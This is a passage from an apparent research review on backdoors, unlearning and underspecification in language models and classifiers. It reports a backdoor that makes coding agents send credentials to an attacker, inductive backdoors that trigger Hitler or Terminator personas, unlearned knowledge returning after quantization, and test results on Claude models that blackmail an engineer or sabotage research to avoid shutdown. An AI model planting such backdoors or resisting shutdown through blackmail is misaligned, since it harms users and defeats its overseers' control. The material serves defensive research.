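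Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied models that fix software. A tag in a code comment made them send a file of credentials to an attacker. A developer unaware of this then fine-tuned the models on normal work and continued with reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for solving software problems. The attack succeeded on these shares of 100 triggered inputs:

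| Parameters | At the start | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Again there is no trend with size. Fine-tuning on clean data can weaken a backdoor even when the trigger never appears, because the backdoor shares weights with the model's normal behaviour. To a first approximation, a small training step changes the loss on triggered inputs in proportion to the inner product of the clean gradient and the backdoor's gradient. This product is usually nonzero in a language model, but it is zero in the three-input classifier, so clean training leaves that classifier's backdoor intact. Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker who prepares a model for later training can preserve far more of the backdoor. In the 7-billion-parameter model, such a backdoor still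 worked on 76% of triggered inputs after that training, while the model solved as many normal tasks as before.

Backdoors from pretraining can survive too. In the 4-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues trained, the attack's success rate over 32 attempts stayed between 91% and 93% after fine-tuning, after training on human preferences and after reinforcement learning. They suggest that their larger models were more vulnerable because larger models retain rare associations better through later training. But before that training, the models had not learned the chat format, so the attack hardly worked and the researchers could not measure how strong each backdoor was. The larger models may instead have learned the backdoor better during pretraining.

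By contrast, Souly and colleagues' pretraining backdoors did not survive. Hu and colleagues mostly used far more poisoned data, about 100 million tokens, but this probably does not fully explain the difference. Their largest model still showed some attack success with only about 500,000 poisoned tokens, not much more than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contain.

### Unlearned knowledge that comes back

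Researchers have tested the hypothesis more directly with knowledge than with backdoors. Machine unlearning methods are meant to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model, for instance by raising its loss on texts containing that knowledge while holding it steady on others. If the model then answers questions about the chosen texts badly, the knowledge may be gone, or the model may still contain it but fail to use it.

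Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model or only hides them. They had a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Knowing the year of one event barely helps in guessing the year of another, so any knowledge of the remaining facts must have been in the weights before retraining. With three unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B, accuracy on the remaining facts returned to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining.

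Facts learned in a recent round of fine-tuning were easier to remove. For invented people's birthdays, two of the three methods kept recovery below 35%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes than pretraining, but they tested only one dataset of fine-tuned facts. If the pattern also holds for backdoors, those learned in pretraining should be harder to remove than those learned in fine-tuning.

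In another experiment, the researchers built a model known to be suppressing its knowledge. They taught it birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the upper half. The lower half still held every birthday, but accuracy on the unlearned ones fell from 98% to 35%, while accuracy on the others stayed at 82%. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%. A network can therefore suppress knowledge it still holds, as the hypothesis describes, and can do so selectively.

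Unlearned knowledge can return without retraining. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning methods that try to protect a model's other abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. This rose to 83% after the researchers rounded the models' weights to 4 bits.

Rounding does this because unlearning changes the weights so little. The 4-bit values in the earlier example are 0.133 apart. Weights of 0.5 and 0.49 both round to 0.467, so a change from one to the other is lost. A shift of 0.01 changes the rounded value of only about one weight in 13. With 8 bits the values are 0.008 apart, so a shift of 0.01 survives. *QUAIL* (2026) formalises this argument.

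This result does reflect surplus precision, but the changes are small partly because of how unlearning is done. Unlearning methods typically use learning rates at least thirty times lower than the peak rate in Llama-3-8B's original training, and they penalise changes to other behaviour. Larger updates in selected parts of the network reduced the problem, although Zhang and colleagues found the results unstable. *KUDA* (2026), a later method that changes the model's internal representations, showed no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits. However, *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing methods tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable, sometimes just by emphasising keywords in the prompt, or to severely damage the rest of the model.

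### Stopping before the model learns the trigger

A developer who trains on untrusted data can try to keep a backdoor from forming. In *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Some training reviews contained a meaningless trigger word and had the wrong label. The model learned the main task before the trigger, so the researchers tried to keep it at the earlier stage with fewer passes through the data, a lower learning rate or less capacity.

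One way to reduce capacity is to train an adapter whose weights all depend on a few numbers, called the bottleneck. In one experiment, narrowing the bottleneck from 32 numbers to 4 cut the attack's success rate from 97.15% to 8.11%, while accuracy on clean reviews fell only from 94.51% to 93.68%. Because the narrowed model also misclassifies about 6% of clean reviews, very little of the backdoor can have remained.

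The defence is weaker when the trigger changes the whole input. With a bottleneck of one number, an unusual sentence structure used as a trigger still worked 42% of the time when 10% of the training data was poisoned, and 66% at 20%. Rewriting reviews in a biblical style worked 61% of the time. For image classifiers, shorter or slower training gave no protection against a faint pattern blended over the whole picture. Limiting the size of the weights has a similar weakness, because Manoj and Blum's guarantee covers only triggers that are small compared with the margin.

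The method also suppresses rare material that the developer wants. Zhu and colleagues mixed 6,920 film reviews with 464 news articles to classify by topic. Narrowing the bottleneck from 32 to 1 reduced performance by 2 percentage points on the reviews and 24 on the news.

The narrow adapter probably has enough capacity for a backdoor. In Zhu and colleagues' formula, each adapter weight is a sum of products, one for each number in the bottleneck, and each product includes a trainable factor used only for that weight. As long as the bottleneck has at least one non-zero number, these factors can produce any set of adapter weights, so the narrow version can represent everything the wide one can. But its weights change more slowly, because the change at each training step is a sum over fewer products. The narrow bottleneck may therefore work much like a lower learning rate, so its success is weak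 evidence about spare capacity.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, attribute a backdoor's strength to how often its trigger recurs in the training data. They prove that an upper bound on the model's error on triggered inputs falls as the trigger becomes more frequent. This fits the results for sentence structure, but frequency cannot be the only factor. When Zhu and colleagues raised the share of reviews containing the meaningless word from 2.5% to 12.5%, the attack's success rate under the tightest bottleneck rose only from 10% to 14%.

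Wang and colleagues' own defence filters the training data and does not change the model's capacity. It searches for words, phrases and structures that recur often, checks which of them flip the model's answers, and removes the examples containing those that do. This cut attack success about eightfold on average, but it requires access to the training data.

### Deleting neurons that clean data leave idle

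If a backdoor sits in spare neurons, a defender can delete the neurons that clean inputs never activate. Liu and colleagues proposed fine-pruning in 2018 for image models. It deletes these neurons and then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data.

Two versions of the three-input classifier show when it works. They give the same score to any ordinary picture, where x₁ and x₂ are not negative and the corner value x₃ is 0:

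- 2 × ReLU(x₁) − 2 × ReLU(x₂) − 4 × ReLU(−x₃)
- 2 × ReLU(x₁) − 2 × ReLU(x₂ − 2x₃)

Both versions also give the picture (1, 0, −1), with its black corner, a score of −2 instead of 2. In the upper version, the backdoor has its own neuron, which is always 0 on clean data, so pruning can remove it without changing the scores of clean pictures. In the lower version, the backdoor shares a neuron with the second feature of the picture. Pruning keeps that neuron because it is necessary for the task, and fine-tuning on clean pictures does not change the weight on x₃ because x₃ is zero in all of them.

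Where fine-pruning works, it shows that the backdoor occupied capacity that clean data did not use. That supports the second premise of the argument, but it is not evidence of suppression. Backdoors and clean data probably often share capacity in large networks, where features overlap across many neurons. Self-repair can also undermine pruning, because other components may take over the work of deleted ones. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Lo and colleagues that models relearn a concept very quickly after researchers prune it out, perhaps because it is so hard to identify all the parts involved.

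### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

Distillation, which Christiano and colleagues used to detect triggers, can also replace a suspect model (the teacher) with a new model that imitates it (the student). The student starts from random weights and learns only from the teacher's outputs, so training does not push it to develop mechanisms that stay suppressed in the teacher.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran probably the cleanest test of the hypothesis in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English only. They then trained two networks, the bilingual model itself and one with random initial weights, to imitate the English-only model on both languages. Both came to match its outputs almost perfectly. But when they were then trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual network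 learned it much faster, while the randomly initialised one learned about as slowly as the English-only model. The same happened with multiplication and division in models that were supposed to know only addition and subtraction.

Networks with almost identical outputs can therefore differ in what their weights retain. The networks in this comparison had the same architecture and number of parameters, so they differed in training history, not capacity. Spare capacity may be necessary for a network to retain suppressed mechanisms, but it does not create them. Testing whether it is necessary would require repeating the comparison with networks of different widths.

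Distillation also works when the teacher is a model that has undergone ordinary unlearning. The student relearns the removed material much more slowly than the teacher, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that never saw the unwanted data. To save computation, Lee and colleagues also tried shrinking the unlearned model's weights and adding noise, then repairing the damage by distillation. More damage made the unlearning more durable but took longer to repair. At its strongest, the method matched retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computation.

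The student can be no better than the behaviour it copies. One unlearning method left the arithmetic teacher with only 62% accuracy on the problems it was meant to keep and 6.8% on those it was meant to lose. Distillation helped less with this teacher than with one that scored 80% and 1.3%. In a test on Gemma-2-2B, a public model with 2 billion parameters, the score on the general-knowledge exam MMLU fell by almost 5 percentage points. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of text they used, 0.015% of the original training data.

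These experiments removed knowledge rather than backdoors. Distillation should also remove a backdoor if the distillation data never trigger it, but a student trained on examples of the teacher misbehaving will learn to misbehave too. The student also has its own free directions, and its random seed determines how it behaves along them.

### Deciding in advance where a capability goes

The remaining approach is to train the network so that a capability can be removed later. In Cloud and colleagues' gradient routing, the developer labels some of the training data, lets those examples update only a chosen part of the network, and deletes that part after training. In the three-input classifier, suspicious pictures could change only w₃, so setting w₃ to zero would remove whatever the classifier had learned from them.

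The labels can be incomplete. Once the chosen part has become useful for a subject, the network also uses it for unlabelled examples of that subject, so the rest of the network has less to learn from them. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In a model with 700 million parameters, they labelled only 20 words connected with virology. After they deleted the chosen part, briefly repaired the model and retrained it on two biology texts, its loss on such texts was still 0.18 higher than before, compared with 0.03 for general text. The biology loss remained higher when they excluded the 20 words from the calculation.

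Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model of Wikipedia. They then counted the fine-tuning steps it took to bring the model's loss on biology articles back to that of a model trained on everything:

| How biology was removed | Steps to relearn it |
|---|---|
| RMU, a standard unlearning method | 50 |
| Leaving biology articles out of training | 325 |
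| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry and earth science | 350 |
| Gradient routing, improved version | 350 |

The gap between 50 and 350 steps is further evidence that ordinary unlearning leaves underlying mechanisms in the network. Part of the routed model's advantage over leaving out biology articles may come from it being slightly worse at everything else. Training it to the same general level took about 6% more computation.

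Here extra capacity seems to help the defender. In a test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted part of the network, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Across models with 8 to 64 million parameters, less Spanish ability leaked into the remaining part of the larger ones. If this trend continues at much larger sizes, unwanted capabilities would be easier to separate out of bigger networks, but nobody can safely infer that it will from models this small.

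However, gradient routing offers little protection against a backdoor that nobody suspects, because the developer has to know what to label. Cloud and colleagues found gradient routing sensitive to the choice of data and network parts, and a user can still supply the missing knowledge in a prompt. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to models that are already pretrained. It moves hazardous knowledge into new experts of a mixture-of-experts model and deletes those experts before release. Some of the knowledge stays in the original weights, and the method uses RMU to remove it, but Deeb and Roger found RMU to be reversible.

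### Behaviour that appears after compression

Compression can bring out behaviour that the full model does not show, because suppression may depend on small weights or small differences between weights. In the ten-neuron example, the weights after safety training are 0.9 and nine times −0.1, which cancel exactly. Rounding to 4 bits turns them into 0.867 and nine times −0.067, so the misbehaviour returns with a strength of 0.27 in the conversations where training had removed it. Pruning the nine smallest weights brings it back at 0.9. Zhang and colleagues' results show that something similar happens in real language models, and ordinary benchmarks may not reveal it, since pruning and rounding often leave their scores almost unchanged. A developer should therefore run safety tests on the exact version that users will get and on every other compressed version.

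## Equal test scores, different behaviour elsewhere

A network can have hidden behaviour that nobody planted, because ordinary training may produce any of several networks that do equally well on the test but behave differently on other inputs. This is called underspecification. A random value of w₃ in the three-input classifier is a small example.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training population. One of its examples has only two adjustable numbers. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate per day and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Data from that period determine the growth rate but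 not β and D separately. The rate is 0.2 a day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Both settings fit the early data equally well, but in the standard model, infections peak at 30% of the population with the first and under 5% with the second. The forecast depends on the values the fitting started from.

A model is underspecified if its data leave open the behaviour someone wants to rely on, even without a large surplus of capacity.

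Training the model again helps to separate underspecification from problems that look similar:

| Problem | Does an ordinary test set reveal it? | Do retrained copies share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Yes | Usually |
| Biased data | No | Yes |
| Backdoor from poisoned data | No | Yes, if the poisoned examples stay in the data |
| Underspecification | No | Often not |

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate biased data with a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. The marks predicted cancer in both the training and test pictures, so the most accurate model for those pictures has to use them, whatever the random seed. An underspecified procedure, by contrast, could have returned a model without the fault, but scores on the ordinary test give no reason to prefer that model.

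### Training the same model fifty times

The method of D'Amour and colleagues follows from this difference:

1. Train the same model several times, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the seed.
2. Check that the copies do about equally well on the ordinary test set.
3. Compare them on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe something the ordinary test does not, such as pictures from a new type of camera.

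If every copy gets worse by the same amount, the new inputs may simply be harder, but if some copies get worse than others, the training procedure does not fully determine how a model behaves on those inputs.

Fifty copies of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures they averaged 19.7%, and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's ordinary score was a poor predictor of its score on the altered pictures. The spread depended greatly on the kind of change. It was only 0.3 points for altered brightness and 0.2 for photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

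Even the small differences between training runs on an ordinary test set are mostly luck. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times and split the test pictures into two halves. The top quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other half. The runs made their errors almost independently, so those with high scores had mostly been lucky with those particular pictures.

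Jordan used this to estimate how much the copies would differ on an unlimited supply of pictures, by subtracting the variation that independent errors would produce. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the remaining standard deviation was 0.034 points on pictures like those used in training and 0.257 on sketches of the same objects. Jordan could not explain why the variation grows when the inputs change.

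### Six copies of a speech recogniser

The contrast can be much sharper in a fine-tuned model. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) fine-tuned six copies of Granite-Speech-2B, a language model that transcribes speech, on 460 hours of clear audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech. The copies differed only in their seed. On held-out LibriSpeech recordings, the gap in word error rate (roughly, the percentage of words a system gets wrong) between the best and worst copies was 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, the gap was 8.57 points.

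The copy with the best LibriSpeech score was the worst on Common Voice. With six copies, that reversal could easily be chance, but a developer who chose the copy with the best held-out score would still have chosen the worst one for these speakers. Three copies of an 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern more weakly, with a spread of 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 on Common Voice.

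All six copies started from identical weights, so the differences cannot come from random initial values, as they do with w₃. The seed set only the order of the recordings and the dropout pattern. With dropout turned off, 78% to 96% of the variation remained in four measures of how unequally the model treats different groups of speakers. The order of the recordings is therefore the most likely cause, although small differences in hardware arithmetic could also have contributed.

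Ginjala and colleagues also tested the copies on Fair-Speech, which records each speaker's ethnicity. Black speakers had the highest error rate, which varied by 4.68 points across the six seeds. The usual uncertainty range for a single run, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. A fairness report based on one training run would therefore look far more certain than it should.

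A larger and more varied training set reduced the seed's effect. Ginjala and colleagues compared the seed's influence with that of a design choice, the number of audio tokens the model receives per second of speech. With 460 hours of recordings, the seed caused more variation in 23 of 30 comparisons. With 960 hours, including 500 hours of more difficult recordings, it did so in only 6.

Raising only the amount of training data, from 100 to 460 hours of clear recordings, increased the variation between seeds by a factor of 1.37. Making three passes through the 460 hours instead of one also increased it. The variety of the data probably matters more than the amount, but an experiment meant to separate their effects was inconclusive.

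### Which jailbreaks work depends on the run

The same question arises for safety training, which teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to comply anyway. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a jailbreak that works on one model also works on another trained the same way.

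Chang and colleagues started from a public collection of models with one billion parameters. The collection covers 25 data recipes, which are different ways of choosing and filtering the pretraining text, and has three pretraining runs with different seeds for each recipe. The researchers safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, which made 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For each model and prompt, they recorded the share of answers that were not refusals, then correlated these shares between pairs of models.

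| What the two models have in common | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, but different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Rerunning pretraining on the same data therefore changed the pattern of weaknesses, and changing the data as well added a much smaller change. The rerun had the larger effect in all 25 recipes.

These figures include a correction for noise. If a model complies with a prompt half the time, its measured share over 20 answers has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. To estimate the noise, Chang and colleagues correlated each model's odd-numbered answers with its even-numbered ones. If the two halves correlate at h, the reliability of all 20 answers together is 2h/(1 + h). They divided the correlation between two models by the square root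 of the product of their reliabilities. For example, if h is 0.90 for both models, each reliability is 0.947, and a measured correlation of 0.77 becomes 0.81.

A model's weaknesses are mostly not determined by its pretraining seed. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, so the initial weights and the order of the data were the same. After safety training, models from these repeated runs correlated with one another and with the original at 0.844 on average. For the same recipe, models from a single run correlated at 0.985 and models with different pretraining seeds at 0.814. Reusing the seed closed less than a fifth of the gap between those two figures. The two repeats correlated at only 0.851, although they used the same hardware and software. Graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding slightly, and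 these differences can grow over a long training run.

Models that shared only their initial weights, or only the order of their training data, were no more alike than models that shared neither.

The data recipe affects how often a model fails. It accounted for 49% of the variation in the overall rate of non-refusal, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the safety-training seed. Even so, comparing two recipes using one model from each put them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per recipe. The most effective attack is even less consistent. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the one that worked best on a given model also worked best on another pretraining run of the same recipe in only 27% of pairs.

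The main measurements come from a program that detects refusals but misses many of them. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, which an audit corrected to 28%. Human labels for four of the models still showed the same pattern, with models from the same run more alike than models from different runs. No model had more than a billion parameters, so the size of the effect in today's leading models is unknown. For the small models, a red team's list of working jailbreaks applies to the training run it tested, and only partly to other runs with the same data and safety training.

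### Larger language models agree more on ordinary text

On ordinary text, larger models differ less from one seed to another, the opposite of what we would expect if surplus capacity made behaviour arbitrary. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five runs at each of five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 to 410 million parameters. At many points in training, they measured how much the runs' next-token probabilities differed.

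At the start, all runs gave nearly equal probabilities to every token. They became more alike up to about step 256, when they mainly reproduced how common each token is. Then they moved apart until about step 2,000, as they began to use the preceding text in somewhat different ways. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest did not and ended about as far apart as they had begun. Every model's predictions improved throughout, even while the runs were moving apart.

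All sizes trained on the same text, so the larger models had more capacity for each token, and they still agreed more. They may agree more because they predict the text better, since models that predicted it perfectly would all give the same probabilities. On rare tokens, however, the runs ended further apart than they had started. Fehlauer and colleagues saw broadly the same phases when the models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Neither test included inputs such as jailbreak prompts, so the results do not establish that larger models agree on those, and the divergence on rare tokens is some reason to doubt it.

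Earlier work on smaller networks found a similar effect of width. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) reports that variation due to the randomness of training falls as networks get wider. In *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019), wide networks trained on 80 noisy points from a sine wave learned much more similar curves than narrow ones. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) attributes dependence on the initial weights to limited width. These findings mostly concern inputs like the training data.

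### Spare capacity or chaotic training?

Identically trained models may differ because training magnifies tiny disturbances. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Butterfly Effect* by copying a network at some point in training, changing one copy slightly, and training both on the same examples in the same order. In image classifiers, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to make the copies reach different solutions. Changes made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect.

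Their main measure of separation was the loss barrier, how far the training loss rises along the straight line between the two sets of weights. A barrier can appear between networks that compute the same function with their neurons in a different order. But matching up the neurons did not lower it, so the networks had probably learned different functions. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) had already compared the effect of changing one random bit of the initial weights with that of all the usual sources of randomness together. Jordan repeated the experiment and reports that the single bit produced as much disagreement as the other sources combined, though this depended on the length of training. This sensitivity would explain why Chang and colleagues' repeated runs did not reproduce the original's weaknesses.

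Chaotic training and spare capacity are compatible explanations, however. Instability affects which solution a run reaches, but it changes behaviour only if the data allow solutions that behave differently. A linear classifier with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, and Jordan found that its accuracy varied by less than 0.01 percentage points between runs. Comparing seeds can reveal underspecification but cannot rule it out, because runs can agree even when the data do not determine their behaviour. If every copy of the three-input classifier started with w₃ at 5, for example, all of them would misclassify the same pictures with black corners.

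D'Amour and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that excess capacity is responsible. They analysed networks with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and fixed, in the limit of very large networks and datasets. Two such networks with different random weights have the same test error. Yet for either network, there is a small shift of all the inputs that can triple its error while hardly affecting the other's. This links excess parameters to differences that test error doesn't reveal, but an adversary has to choose the shift to suit one particular network.

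The refusal experiment suggests that spare capacity, in the strict sense, does not explain why its models differed from run to run. They were trained on 100 billion tokens, or 100 per parameter. At Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, the weights could store only 0.036 bits per token, too little to fit the data exactly. A model can therefore be too small to memorise its data and still have many ways of predicting it about equally well. Safety training uses far less text, which should leave more freedom, but changing its seed made almost no difference to which jailbreaks worked.

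Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, traced such differences to models' internal representations. They trained 278 small transformers, each with a different seed, on artificial statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities appeared only as codes, so the models had to learn their locations from the statements. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. The four cities in each training question were either all in the Americas or all outside them.

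The models' pretraining losses were within 5% of one another. After fine-tuning, the typical model correctly answered 89% of new questions of the same kind, but accuracy on questions that mixed the two regions ranged from 7% to 50%. Pretraining loss was a poor predictor, since only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 best.

Yang and Park then changed the internal representations to test whether they were the cause. Models that received every city's true coordinates throughout training reached 90% on the mixed questions, compared with 17% for models that received none or shuffled ones. Training two poor models to copy a good model's internal activations before and during fine-tuning raised their accuracy to 27% and 28%, but training them to copy its outputs did not help. A similar transfer worked in Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters. As with Lee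 and colleagues' bilingual networks, models with similar outputs can differ in what they readily learn next.

One of Yang and Park's experiments does suggest that freedom in the weights makes test scores less informative. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model with a poor map of the cities could rebuild its representation and learn the training questions anyway. When they limited how fast the representation could change, such models did badly on the ordinary test too. Accuracy on that test then ranged from 10% to 86%, and its correlation with accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 0.51 to 0.67. However, the experiment restricted how freely the weights could move without changing how many there were.

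An experiment to separate the effects of capacity and training instability would have to vary the two independently. Researchers could train networks of several widths, with the same depth and data, to the same loss. At each width, they would copy the network at various points in training, disturb one copy, and continue training both, as Kwok and colleagues did. They would then count how often the two copies disagree on ordinary inputs and on stress tests. If instability is the main cause, disagreement should shrink at every width as the disturbance comes later, and networks with equally stable training should disagree about equally, whatever their width. If capacity matters in itself, wider networks should disagree more on the stress tests even when training is equally stable.

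A complementary test would start from a finished network and search for weights that leave the ordinary test loss almost unchanged but alter the stress-test answers as much as possible. The largest change found would indicate how loosely the data constrain stress-test behaviour at that width, whether or not ordinary training ever reaches those weights. Kwok and colleagues' comparison is inconclusive because their wider, more stable network was also shallower, and because a barrier in the training loss does not measure behaviour on unusual inputs.

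### Narrow training with broad effects

Some unexpected behaviour reflects the training data. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which it used 19th-century names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it lived in that century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said that the United States had 38 states. Related experiments had shown that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

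The training examples are equally consistent with a model that gives old-fashioned answers to everything and one that does so only when asked for a bird. Betley and colleagues suggest that the broad behaviour is simpler for a model trained on many 19th-century texts but nothing by a modern speaker who uses old names only for birds. They cite work by Turner and colleagues on bad medical advice, where confining the bad behaviour to medicine required larger weights for the same fit to the training data. Their explanation is after the fact, and they have no general way to predict such effects.

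This is still underspecification, but the inductive bias may lead training to much the same solution each time, out of the many with equal test scores. Models retrained with new seeds could then all show the same unexpected behaviour. The behaviour also does not need idle capacity of its own, because fine-tuning can draw on knowledge the model already has and uses.

Attackers could exploit this. Betley and colleagues assembled 90 facts that match Hitler's biography but are individually harmless, such as a liking for Wagner. A filter for harmful examples would remove few of them, yet a model fine-tuned on them adopted Hitler's persona. When the researchers put these facts in a distinctive format and mixed them into a dataset that was 97% ordinary examples, the model adopted the persona only when prompts used that format.

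In an inductive backdoor, neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour occurs in the fine-tuning data. One model was fine-tuned on the benevolent goals of the Terminator character in the later Terminator films. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, the setting of the first film, the model could adopt the goals of that film's murderous Terminator instead. Defenders who searched the fine-tuning data for a trigger would not find one, because the model learned the link between the year and the character in pretraining.

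In another experiment, whether a model generalised in this way depended on the seed. Betley and colleagues trained a model to act as a particular US president when the prompt contained a number such as 57201609, in which the digits 16 stand for the sixteenth president, Abraham Lincoln. They left some presidents out of the training data. With some seeds, accuracy on the missing presidents jumped from chance level to 100% during the second pass through the data. With others, it stayed near chance. The training loss fell equally smoothly in both groups, so it could not be used to tell which copies had learned to respond to triggers they had never seen.

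### Training on cases like the test

Developers' choice of training data can also produce models that score equally on a test but behave differently elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In different dilemmas, a model can sabotage research, frame someone for a crime, or blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

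Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant resisted the temptation, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. Training on examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger, 85-million-token set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

Training on 3 million tokens of a different kind of data produced the same improvement. This data consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. The assistant never faces a dilemma itself, so the training is much less like the test.

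Despite their similar test scores, the models differed in a separate automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour in other situations. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve audit results, whereas the model trained to give advice did best in the audit's overall category for misaligned behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like cases risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much elsewhere.

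In a separate experiment, documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs also cut the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, although this material was unlike the test. Improvements from the constitutional documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

The released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the artificial dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to get the broader training. The two models also differ in other ways, so the controlled experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 are better evidence that the training data caused the difference.

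## Whether larger or smaller networks are more reliable under distribution shift

According to the last clause of the argument, the more surplus capacity a network has, the less its good test results justify relying on it when the population of inputs changes.

A larger network could make fewer mistakes on unusual inputs and still be harder to judge from its test score. Suppose every small network scores 90% on the ordinary test and 70% on pictures from a new camera, while large networks all score 95% on the ordinary test but between 75% and 90% on the new pictures. The large networks are more reliable, but a buyer can't predict their accuracy on the new pictures as precisely from the ordinary test. Most studies measure only accuracy under shift, so they provide only indirect evidence about how well test scores predict that accuracy.

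### Rare groups and memorised exceptions

Photographs of waterbirds usually have water in the background, so a classifier can score well by using the background instead of the bird. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the correct label in the training data but has no causal connection to it. A classifier that relies on the background fails on waterbirds photographed on land.

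Larger networks can make this problem worse, as Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They used Waterbirds, a collection of such bird pictures, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The CelebA task was to tell blond hair from other hair, and very few of the blond people were men. With ordinary training, networks of every size did badly on the worst group, the combination of label and spurious feature with the highest error. The researchers then applied a standard remedy, which gives examples from small groups more weight in the training loss so that all groups count equally.

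| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Large enough to fit all the data | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Large enough to fit all the data | 0% | 42.4% at best |

The larger models had lower average test error, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen them, even though they did badly on the rare groups.

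Suppose that 950 of 1,000 training pictures fit the pattern and 50 are exceptions. A rule based on the background is right for all 950 and wrong for all 50. A rule based on the bird's shape is harder to apply and gets 20% of each group wrong. A small network can learn only one of these rules. If training weights both groups equally, the background rule has an average error of 50% and the shape rule 20%, so the network learns the shape rule.

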